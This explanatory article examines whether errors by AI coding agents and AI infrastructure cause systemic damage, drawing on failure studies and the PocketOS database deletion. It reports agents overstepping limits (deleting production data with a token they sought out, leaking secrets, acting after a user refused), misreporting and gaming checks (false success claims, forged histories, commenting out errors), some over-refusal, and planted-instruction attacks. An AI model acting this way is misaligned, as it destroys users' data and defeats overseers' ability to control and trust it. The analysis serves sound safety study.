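# Can mistakes by AI coding agents and AI infrastructure cause systemic operational damage?

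## What coding agents and AI infrastructure do, and when a failure is systemic

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, plans, and runs commands or edits files itself. Software teams use coding agents to fix bugs, add features, change settings on cloud servers and release new versions. The agents depend on AI infrastructure, the shared services that AI systems run on or through, such as the service that hosts the model or the connector that links the model to a database. A mistake in an agent or in one of these services can cause operational damage, meaning harm to working systems and the data in them. The damage may be limited to an hour of one programmer's time, but it is systemic when one fault harms many organisations or services through something they share or through links between them.

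Coding agents are recent but already common. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines in the record of changes. It estimated that 22.20% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026, with a high estimate of 28.66%. These figures are rough, partly because users can switch the traces off.

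### How a coding agent works

The language model inside an agent can only produce text. The acting falls to the harness, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as the non-learned code around the model. Robbes and colleagues describe the loop between the two in four steps:

1. The harness sends the model the task description.
2. The model replies, and the harness searches the reply for tool calls, which are short structured requests to run a command, open a file or search the web.
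3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, in some set-ups only after asking the user for permission.
4. The harness adds the result to the history of the exchange and sends the whole history back to the model.

The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and the user sees that reply as the final answer.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a manual page for the company's coding agent, describes how the agent might respond to the instruction "fix the failing tests". It might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's agent Codex by one of its engineers, reports that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model chooses each later step from the result of the one before, so a wrong guess early on stays in the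 history and later steps build on it.

Code suggestion tools, the older kind of AI help, propose the next few lines while a programmer types. In GitHub's Copilot, the editor applies an inline suggestion only if the user explicitly accepts it, according to GitHub's *Application card* for that feature. The programmer then runs, tests and releases the code, and can catch a bad line at each step. Copilot also has an agent mode. According to GitHub, the agent picks the files to change, offers edits and terminal commands for approval, and repeats until it has finished the task. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a study of 547 reported agent failures, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) call this shift from suggestion to execution the primary source of the risks they examined.

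How closely a person watches the loop varies. Many agents have a plan mode, in which they can inspect a project but not change it, and an act mode, in which they can edit files and run programs. Some harnesses need the user's approval to run any command that is not on an approved list. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found three layers of checks in Claude Code: fixed rules that match patterns in a command, a language model that rates its risk, and a dialogue with the user. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a task, skip the dialogue. Codex has four layers, including a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a command can access.

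Step-by-step human approval is also becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. In this mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change partly by citing the company's own figure that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many of them clicked by reflex, but it also grants that most prompts probably concerned routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that people had stopped reading.

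### The systems an agent can reach

Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, so what an agent can damage depends largely on how the user's company has set up its systems.

The production environment is the live system that customers use. Staging is a copy for testing, where a broken change doesn't harm customers. A program gets access to either one with a token, a secret string that grants certain permissions, such as reading or deleting a database. A token works for anyone who has it, so an agent that finds one in a settings file can use every permission attached to it.

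Many companies define their infrastructure in code. They describe their servers, networks and databases in text files, and a tool creates or removes the real ones to match, so removing a few lines of text can remove a database.

Backups are spare copies of data, and they help only if the action that destroys the original cannot also reach the copies. Automated deployment uses scripts to test each change and put it into production if the tests pass, often with no person involved. Careful teams add a staged rollout, which releases a change to a small part of a system first and expands it only if nothing breaks. They also prepare a rollback, a way to return the system to an earlier working state.

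Engineers use the term blast radius for everything that a single wrong action can damage. Limiting an access token to the staging environment keeps the blast radius small, while deploying changes automatically without a staged rollout makes it large.

Agents can take irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, as easily as harmless ones. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic warns that the snapshots do not cover databases, deployments and other remote systems.

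### The layers of AI infrastructure

Five layers matter here. *Looking Forward* (2025), a book chapter on agent reliability by Xing and Lin, uses a finer division of eleven layers, from hardware up to agents.

- The model service runs the model on a provider's computers and answers requests over a network. Every agent built on the model depends on it, because each pass through the loop needs a reply from the model. Customers of different clouds may still depend on the same model: Anthropic offers Claude Code through platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. An outage at one cloud would spare the others' customers. A flaw in the model itself might not.
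- A gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they use. IBM's *What is an AI gateway?* describes it as a unified entry point for all traffic with AI models. Development teams depend on it to switch between models and control their use. OpenRouter's *What Is an LLM Gateway?*, written by a company that sells one, reports traffic to hundreds of models and dozens of providers. A gateway makes a company less dependent on any single provider and more dependent on the gateway.
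- A tool connector links a model to outside data and programs. The best-known standard is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic introduced. In Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, a developer exposes data through a server, and AI applications connect to it as clients. Consumers, software developers and large companies all use such connectors. They need safeguards of their own: the sandbox in Codex covers its built-in command tool, Bolin notes, and does not cover tools that arrive through MCP.
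- An agent platform hosts agents and gives them work. On GitHub a developer can assign a written task to an agent, and the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for people to review. The teams that own the code depend on the platform, and so, at one remove, does anyone who installs that code.
- The pipelines that feed a model collect and prepare its training data, or the documents and records that it reads while working. Everyone who uses the model's output depends on them, usually without seeing them.

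Xing and Lin argue that faults in this stack are more likely to travel upward than downward, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. A bug in system software can make the libraries above it unusable, and then the agent above those. An agent's poor choice can also aggravate a weakness in a lower layer.

The dependence also runs through companies and people. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of the developer that trains a model, the deployer that adapts it, the user that puts it to work, and the recipient, who is affected by the result but had no part in producing it. It concludes that no one in the chain has a complete picture of the system. A bank that uses an agent, for example, may not know which weaknesses the model's developer has already found.

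### From a contained failure to a systemic one

Failures of agents and infrastructure fall into three levels: contained, organisation-wide and systemic. A contained failure stays within one tool, project or machine, and somebody can repair it there. An organisation-wide failure stops or damages one organisation's operations, which also harms its customers. A systemic failure is one fault that harms many organisations or services through something they share or through links between them.

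Severity is a different measure. Anthropic graded the harm in flagged coding sessions from 0 (a reversible action in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm across a company), with deleting rows from a production database at 7. Al Hasan and Biswas use five grades that combine the damage with the effort of repair, and their top grade is immediate, irreversible harm. Neither scale has a separate grade for harm to many organisations at once, which matters most here.

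Four tests place an event on the three steps.

The number of people affected can be a misleading measure of how far the harm reached. If a shop's website goes down, the failure is organisation-wide, even if a million shoppers are annoyed. If the company that hosts the website goes down, the failure is systemic because other shops stop trading too, even if fewer people notice.

One test of whether a failure is systemic is whether its victims share a cause. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together because they depend on the same faulty thing. If agents at a thousand companies make mistakes because of one faulty model update, that is a single common-cause failure, whereas unrelated mistakes in the same month are separate failures, however large the total damage. The shared cause has to be specific, and "they all used AI" is too vague to count. Reed and colleagues, writing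 mainly about finance, identify two ways companies come to share a cause: they rely on the same few cloud and model providers, or their agents, trained on overlapping data, arrive at similar strategies without any contact. The danger grows with the size of the fleet, the population of agents in use at the same time. Robbes and colleagues found that a small number of products account for most of the adoption of coding agents.

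A cascade is a failure that spreads by itself from one component to the next through their connections, without needing a new mistake at each stage. Because a cascade takes time, somebody may be able to cut a connection before the failure arrives, whereas a common-cause failure can hit everyone at once.

The severity of a failure depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. A two-hour outage that ends with a rollback can reach as far as a permanent loss of customer records, but the harm differs greatly. Some small events also fall outside the contained class because they are irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a hobbyist's project, the harm stays on one machine, but nobody can repair it. Describing such a loss as narrow and permanent is more accurate than assigning it to a step on the scale.

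### One mistake in three settings

Suppose a programmer at a company that sells concert tickets asks an agent to fix a failing test of how the software handles dates. The test fails because the software mixes up the day and the month. The agent misreads the situation and rewrites the test file to expect the wrong date, so the test passes. The programmer notices the next morning and restores the old file.

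In another version of the story, the agent decides that old test data caused the failure and runs a command to empty the database and rebuild it. The token in the settings file belongs to production, so the command erases the live ticket orders. The company stops selling tickets, and people who already have them cannot get into their concerts.

Now suppose the date code belongs to a free library (a package of ready-made code) that the company maintains and thousands of other firms install. The agent rewrites the test as before. All tests pass, so the automated deployment system publishes a new version. Every firm with automatic updates installs it overnight, and wrong dates begin to appear on invoices, hospital appointments and delivery schedules.

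| Test | Test file | Ticket database | Shared library |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the harm reach? | One file in one project | One company and its customers | Thousands of firms |
| Did the victims share a cause? | Only one victim | Only one organisation | Yes, the same faulty release |
| Did it spread by itself? | No | Only to services inside the company that read the database | Yes, through automatic updates |
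| Could anyone undo it? | Yes, in a minute | Only as far as the backups allow | The release, yes; the wrong records, firm by firm and perhaps not all |
| Step on the scale | Contained | Organisation-wide | Systemic |

The agent made the same mistake with the test file and the library. The mistake with the library did more harm only because automated deployment carried it to thousands of installations. A staged rollout might have limited the faulty release to a handful of firms, and a firm that tests updates before installing them might have avoided the harm entirely.

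### Four possible sources of an event

Such an event can start in four ways. In an AI error, the model produces a wrong answer or picks a wrong action during ordinary use. In a human error, a person gives a mistaken instruction, grants a token too many permissions or approves a command without reading it. A fault in ordinary automation, such as a bug in a deployment script, involves no model. An attack is deliberate and may work through an agent, for example when someone hides instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

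Researchers already make some of these distinctions. Al Hasan and Biswas limit their study to operational safety, which they define as concerning unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use, so they exclude attacks. Xing and Lin treat ambiguous instructions separately from malicious ones. Ambiguous cases are hard to classify because a person wrote the vague instruction and the model interpreted it in a harmful way, so either can fairly be given some of the blame.

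We can't say clearly whether AI mistakes cause systemic damage unless we separate them from other causes of failure. Counting an attacker's work as an AI mistake overstates how error-prone agents are. Blaming every deletion on human error because someone issued the access token understates it, and a company that sells agents has a motive to do this. Different causes also need different remedies, since a more accurate model won't fix a buggy deployment script. AI infrastructure can also fail without any AI error. For example, a bad configuration file that stops a gateway may halt every agent behind it while the models work perfectly.

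Real events often combine these sources, so it helps to ask separately what started the event and what allowed it to grow. In the ticket company, the agent's misreading started the loss of the database, and a person allowed it by leaving a production token in a settings file. The faulty library could also have come from an engineer who ordered the agent to change the test, a build script that packaged the wrong file, or a thief who published the release with a stolen token. The firms that installed it would see the same wrong dates in every case, so they could not identify the cause from the dates alone.

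## How an agent's error becomes a damaging action

An agent's error usually passes through several steps before it harms a working system. The agent makes a false assumption about its environment or drops an instruction, then plans from that error. Its permissions allow the plan, and it carries it out. It often then reports success, which hides the damage and delays the repair. A check at any of these steps can stop the error or limit the damage.

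In September 2025, a developer reported that a coding agent's errors had crashed a live system, in a public problem report on GitHub (issue 8549, retold by Al Hasan and Biswas). The developer wanted a patch for a program running on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network, and told the agent: "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited the settings file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added a package for Amazon's storage service without checking that it works on Cloudflare Workers, and pushed the code before the developer had reviewed it. The live system crashed. When the developer objected to the edited settings, the agent said it had restored them and that a comparison with the old version showed no changes, but the changes were still there. The developer had to do an emergency rollback and lost several hours.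 All of this is the developer's own account.

### Where the chain can break

The Cloudflare agent made both kinds of initial error. It dropped an instruction and assumed a package would run where it could not.

Checking the real system is often enough to correct an agent's false belief. In issue 9551, an agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of the live code, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code and rebuilding the system. Opening the live files would have shown the mistake. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found a wrong diagnosis of the project in 11.56% of the breakdowns it identified. The most common cause, in 41.01% of those wrong diagnoses, was that the agent acted before gathering enough information.

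More information doesn't help when an agent fails to follow an instruction it already has. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database during a freeze on code changes. Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of broken constraints to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Writing the instruction in capitals offers little protection. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities, so the agent can still do just as much damage. A lock on the Cloudflare settings file that the agent couldn't remove would have made its failure to follow the instruction harmless.

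The error can next be caught in the plan, before anything has changed. This seems to have happened in issue 9551, since the agent later wrote that it "would have broken a working production system". In a case from Tang and colleagues, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent edited the project's infrastructure code, written for a tool called Terraform, and the edit replaced the store of user accounts, destroying existing users' data. A later edit would have deleted the store again, but an error message revealed this, and the developer told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery. Terraform can list every deletion before making it, so someone who read that list might have saved the original accounts too.

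An agent can carry out a bad plan only if it has the access to do so. The Cloudflare agent could edit the settings and push code to the live system, so nothing prevented its plan from causing the crash. In issue 9637, a developer asked an agent to find out why a web service was returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's computer for credentials, took secrets from a settings file it could read, and put them into a command that sent them to an outside service's logs.

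A permission prompt helps only if a refusal blocks the action. In issue 7525, a developer was building a filter against offensive usernames. The filter contained a list of offensive words, which the agent treated as forbidden content. The agent asked to change the file, the developer selected "no", and the agent deleted the code anyway. Jarmak distinguishes between an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, and an effective gate, which stops it.

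Error messages help agents correct some mistakes during execution. Tang and colleagues report that agents themselves corrected 20.21% of malformed commands, compared with 2.99% of all breakdowns whose repair appeared in the logs. They attribute the difference to the computer's immediate feedback. However, a well-formed command that deletes the wrong database returns no error.

An agent can also keep making damaging changes for hours. In issue 6787, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work, which put 23 days of development at risk. Stopping after the first failed repair would have saved most of the code. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in realistic projects, concludes that in addition to refusing unsafe requests, an agent must choose operations that need the fewest privileges and keep the project's existing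 state intact. The benchmark's sandboxes do not fully reproduce the permissions and shared accounts of a real company, so even a perfect score would not prove that an agent is safe in production.

### When the report hides the damage

An honest report gives the user a chance to restore a backup or roll back before further work depends on the error. Al Hasan and Biswas distinguish three kinds of misreporting in the 547 cases they confirmed. In 86 cases (15.7%), the agent made an unsupported claim to have done something, which they call deception. In 53 it produced forged evidence, such as a fake log, and in 50 it presented unchecked work as sound. A case can fall into more than one category. The labels describe the agent's output, whether or not it intended to mislead.

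Forged evidence can lead the user to look for a fault in the wrong place. In issue 7268, a user told an agent to keep the design of a data-collection component. The agent rewrote the component, the new code crashed, and the agent then invented a change history that shifted the blame to the user. A developer who believed that history would have searched for the fault in their own work.

False reports are also common in ordinary sessions. Tang and colleagues found them in 22.58% of breakdowns. In one example, a developer asked an agent to check item by item whether a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. When the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column it needed.

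In the same study, breakdowns became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because training rewards working code and finished tasks, which are easier to measure than honest reporting. The share of false reports could also have grown because other errors declined faster.

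Experiments confirm that finishing a task is poor evidence that an agent acted safely. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of harness and model on 328 cases each, for a total of 6,560 runs, and judged task completion and safety separately. The agents behaved unsafely in 68.0% of the runs, and they finished the task in 97.38% of those unsafe runs. The completion rate was lower in the other runs, at about 86%, partly because some of them broke down for technical reasons.

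The 68.0% comes from a test of resistance to attack, so it is not a rate of spontaneous error. Zhou and colleagues planted hostile content in every case, such as an instruction hidden in a document. Their set-up also answered permission prompts automatically, so no person could refuse. Side effects of ordinary mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a user who looks only at the finished work can miss a side effect whatever caused it.

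The finished work itself may also be wrong. Jarmak reports an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the problem in only 44% of them.

### What users' complaints show

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub repositories of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure, which reduced the pool to 789. The first author and two other annotators then read those issues and discarded set-up errors, feature requests and bugs without operational impact, leaving 547.

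The two annotators trained on 100 issues and then independently coded sets of 30 and 39 issues. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. All three then coded the remaining issues and settled disagreements by discussion.

Their five severity grades are:

- 1 (negligible): a trivial problem of style.
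- 2 (low): code that is harder to maintain.
- 3 (medium): silent degradation, such as disabling a security check so that tests pass.
- 4 (high): severe damage that people can repair with extensive manual work.
- 5 (critical): immediate and irreversible harm.

They rated 176 cases high and 150 critical. Together these 326 cases make up nearly 60% of the total.

An error can be rated critical even when many companies could absorb the loss. In issue 6916, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a database for 35 megabytes of development data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent never checked the data's size or the prices, chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. Al Hasan and Biswas rated the error critical,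 although the loss built up slowly.

The most common failure was breaking a constraint, which happened in 40.4% of cases. Agents carried out destructive operations, such as deleting data without authorisation, in 24.5% of cases and got around an access limit in 18.3%. The figures overlap because one case can involve several failures. In the Cloudflare case, the agent broke a constraint and then gave a false report about it.

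System degradation, a broad category ranging up to crashes of live systems, followed in 75.1% of cases. Data loss followed in 31.1% and security breaches in 18.5%, and 48 cases caused financial losses.

Over 65% of the failures arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Both tasks require an agent to make changes, and Al Hasan and Biswas argue that the danger grows with its power to do so. Their figures support this only moderately. They rated 65.1% of the bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of the configuration failures high or critical, compared with somewhat under half for documentation and optimisation. Developers may also use agents more for bug fixing than for other tasks, which would raise the number of reported failures even if the risk per task were the same.

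### Why the agents failed

Al Hasan and Biswas identified seven contributing factors, and a case could have more than one.

| Contributing factor | Cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritisation failure | 244 (44.6%) | The agent pursues the main task and drops a limit that the user set |
| Security criticality blindness | 141 (25.8%) | The agent handles a file of secrets like any other text file |
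| Agentic hallucination | 136 (24.9%) | The agent works from a plausible but false picture of the system |
| Tool and API misconfiguration | 134 (24.5%) | The agent relies on what the model learned in training and does not check the target system |
| Reward exploitation | 122 (22.3%) | The agent removes the sign of a problem and leaves the problem |
| Contextual retrieval failure | 105 (19.2%) | The agent loses track of the system's current state, often in a long session |
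| Safety guardrail over-triggering | 15 (2.7%) | The agent treats harmless work as forbidden |

The Cloudflare agent dropped the developer's limit on existing code, a failure to prioritise instructions, and added an untested package, a misconfiguration. The Azure agent also acted without checking. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute that case to a lack of cost awareness and a silent default to expensive settings. In Issue 5854, an example of reward exploitation, an agent that was supposed to fix mismatched data types commented out the code that raised the errors, which hid the faults without fixing them.

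These factors are less certain than the damage. Users rarely publish a full record of a session, so the annotators had to infer causes from complaints. Some of the evidence is the agent's own explanation, such as its statement in issue 5854 that it had been "taking shortcuts". Such explanations may be wrong, because a model generates them the same way it generates any other text, and the same study documents agents that invented explanations.

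It is also unclear how often the model causes the error and how often the software around it does. Al Hasan and Biswas examined this in only 15 cases and attributed 9 to the model and 6 to the surrounding software, a result they call preliminary. The cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the model's true share could lie anywhere between about a third and five-sixths. Jarmak's literature review concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues partly supports this, because the agents' behaviour changed when the same model ran in a different harness.

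### How common serious damage is

The complaints can't show how often agents cause damage, because people tend to report bad failures and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The finding that nearly 60% of cases were high or critical is therefore weak evidence about the average session. The sample consists of public reports, largely about a few popular tools, and the paper's monthly counts end in January 2026, before the release of today's models.

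Tang and colleagues instead started from session logs, which came from 1,639 code repositories and covered September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find breakdowns, moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed unsupported claims and left 16,118 breakdowns. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

Of these breakdowns, 90.50% only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 cases (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,870 sessions. The 11 cases include an agent that finalised a software release without confirmation and one that rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In five of them, the damage reached systems outside the project.

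The two studies found similar kinds of failure, with broken constraints accounting for 40.4% of the complaints and 38.33% of the breakdowns in sessions. But 27.4% of the complaints involved irreversible harm, compared with 0.07% of the breakdowns. Most of that gap probably arises because a developer who loses a database files an issue, while one who only has to repeat an instruction corrects the agent and carries on.

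The session study probably gives the better idea of how rare serious damage is, but its figure may be too low. It misses damage that nobody noticed during the session. The Azure database, for example, would have looked like a success because the bill came months later. The logs come from developers who chose to publish them, so private company systems are under-represented. The language model that graded severity also agreed with the experts on only 64 of 100 sampled cases. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with another model, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of breakdowns, but the true rate could still be many times higher than 0.07%.

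Human supervision also limited the damage. Of the repairs recorded in the logs, 91.49% came only after the developer objected. Developers tend to delegate larger tasks to agents that run from a command line, and 7.82% of these agents' damage cases involved systems outside the project, compared with 1.60% for agents inside a code editor. Tang and colleagues doubt that constant review can continue as agents work for longer on their own.

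Better models may reduce the risk. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested agents on office tasks and counted unintended harmful actions, such as sending an email to the wrong person. The share of tasks with such an action fell from 26% for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026, although GPT-4's result comes from an earlier version of the test. The best models completed the most tasks and did the least harm, but they still made basic mistakes that were occasionally irreversible.

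The headline figures of the four studies measure different things:

| Source | What it counted | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures that users reported | Nearly 60% high or critical | Users tend to report bad failures |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 breakdowns in logged sessions | 0.07% hard to reverse | Misses damage that nobody noticed in the session |
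| Zhou and colleagues | 6,560 runs with planted hostile content | 68.0% unsafe | Measures resistance to attack |
| Styles and Miller | 690 office tasks for each model | 1.9% with unintended harm (Claude Fable 5) | Covers office work, not software in production |

### How far the harm reached

Most of these failures were contained. Nine in ten of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found damaged no system, and 75.80% of the damage that did occur affected only the code or the task at hand. The deleted lines in issue 6787 and the Azure bill also affected only one project or account, though the money could not be recovered.

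A minority of incidents affected a whole organisation. The Cloudflare crash stopped a live system, and the Terraform edit destroyed the accounts of a service's users. The exact size of this minority is unknown because Al Hasan and Biswas recorded the type of damage but not how many people or organisations it affected. Their category of system degradation, for example, covers both a developer's broken test set-up and a crashed production system.

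Neither study describes a systemic failure. That is weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because both methods would tend to miss them. A GitHub issue usually describes one user's project, and a session log covers one conversation, so neither would show that the same fault had hit many companies at once. Many users saw the same few products drop instructions in similar ways, but each was affected by a separate error in a separate task.

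## Deleted databases and failed recovery

In at least three cases since July 2025, a coding agent has deleted a live database. The errors behind the deletions differed, but in each case the owner had reason to think the data was permanently lost, and a usable copy turned out to exist. Much of the harm came from the time it took to learn that a copy existed.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud platform that lets developers run applications without setting up servers. An AI coding agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent came with Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

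Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who posted a long account on the social network X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which Railway stores a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
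3. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses. The token also allowed anyone who held it to delete volumes, which Crane says he did not know.
5. The agent sent one request, with the command to delete the volume, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
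6. The volume held the production database and its backups, so PocketOS lost access to both.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. The newest backup PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing firms that had joined recently, but their accounts did not exist in the restored database. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

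Cursor advertises that its guardrails can stop an agent from destroying a production environment, but Crane accuses the company of marketing safety that it does not deliver. He cites an earlier case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in plan mode after an agent deleted files despite being told to stop. It is unclear why the guardrails failed at PocketOS. One possible reason is that the agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and a filter that looks for dangerous commands could easily classify such a request as harmless.

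### Where Crane and Railway disagree

A few days later, Railway engineer Abdelwahab gave the company's version in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called the deletion command on a production volume, and that the API executed the command immediately, with no way to undo it. The two sides disagree about the token, the backups and who was to blame.

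Crane wrote that customers cannot limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Crane was wrong about environments and projects, but much of his complaint about operations holds, because the only option Railway lists with permissions for particular actions is a login system for outside applications. PocketOS could therefore have confined its token to one project, but probably could not have created an ordinary token that could only manage web addresses.

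Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the agent's request made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems. If so, a copy survived, and the many headlines about deleted backups are not quite right. But the copy made no practical difference over the weekend, because PocketOS could neither see it nor use it.

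Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the model's share of responsibility for a later article. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). He also said the agent had used an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delay on deletions. Railway added the delay there within days, which suggests it accepted some fault. Tom's Hardware interprets the blog post the same way in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and says it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

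Crane also warned customers about Railway's MCP connector for AI agents, which the company had promoted the day before the deletion. The connector played no part in the deletion, because the agent called the API directly, but Crane believed that it relied on the same unrestricted tokens. According to Abdelwahab, users of the connector log in through a browser and choose which projects it can reach, and its tokens expire quickly. He claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" through it, but an agent can still misuse a tool that it has permission to use.

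### What the agent was doing, how long the outage lasted and what came back

News reports describe the agent's task differently. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. In Crane's account, the task was in staging and the agent's error was its choice of remedy, which fits neither description well. But Jacobs is partly right, because the agent could access a token that worked in production.

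The OECD summary also reports a 30-hour outage. That figure probably comes from Crane's post, where he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again on its old backup by then, so the outage was probably shorter than 30 hours, though the gap in the records lasted longer.

Crane announced in a follow-up post that Railway had recovered the missing three months of data. Tom's Hardware dates the post to 27 April, while Leib places the announcement on Sunday 26 April, a difference that time zones could explain. AI Incident Database's *Cursor*, a list of incidents involving the product, also records that Railway helped recover the data. Jacobs treats the loss as permanent, and Techzine says that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which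 he soon updated.

Railway almost certainly did restore the data, because Crane had publicly attacked the company and would have had good reason to contradict a false claim. It is less certain that Railway restored everything. Abdelwahab says that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full", but no outsider seems to have checked. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still described significant gaps on 4 May, but also quoted a Railway spokeswoman as saying that the company had restored the data.

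Both Crane and Cooper say that Railway took only 30 minutes to recover the database after the two men made contact. The spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the request, so a human misunderstanding prolonged the damage from the AI's error. Crane's posts are not entirely consistent about Cooper's response. In the first, Cooper replies to Crane's alert that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", while in the later one Cooper acts as soon as he finds out.

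### Four barriers that were missing

A narrower token, a confirmation step, separate backups or a delay before deletion could each have changed the outcome, in different ways.

If the token had only been able to manage web addresses, Railway would have refused the request and PocketOS would have lost nothing. A token that worked only in staging would probably have protected the production volume too. However, the agent had already responded to one access problem by searching the files for another credential, and it might have done the same after a refusal. A narrow token therefore protects a database only if no broader token is stored on the same machine.

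The value of a confirmation step depends on who has to confirm. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, but an agent could probably look up the name and type it. A confirmation request sent to Crane's phone would have worked better, because the deletion would have waited for his answer. If he had read the message and not approved it by reflex, he would almost certainly have refused to delete a production volume for a staging task.

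A confirmation prompt is also weak protection when people are mistaken about what they are deleting. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost production data through the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) explains that a database would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them and picked the wrong one. The post mentions no agent, so this looks like a human error. Someone in that position would have confirmed the deletion without hesitation, unless the prompt had also shown what the volume contained.

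With separate backups, PocketOS could have restored a recent copy on Friday evening without waiting for Railway, although the deletion would still have interrupted service. If those backups had been daily, the rental firms would have lost at most a day of bookings, and most of Saturday's customers would have been in the system. Railway's disaster backup was also out of the agent's reach, but only Railway could retrieve it, so it did not help until the right person at the company heard about the problem.

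Delayed deletion would have helped PocketOS most, because it required no foresight from the company. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before destroying a volume and emailed the owner a link to restore it. If the API had done the same, Crane could have undone the deletion within minutes of noticing it. A reply in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour grace period.

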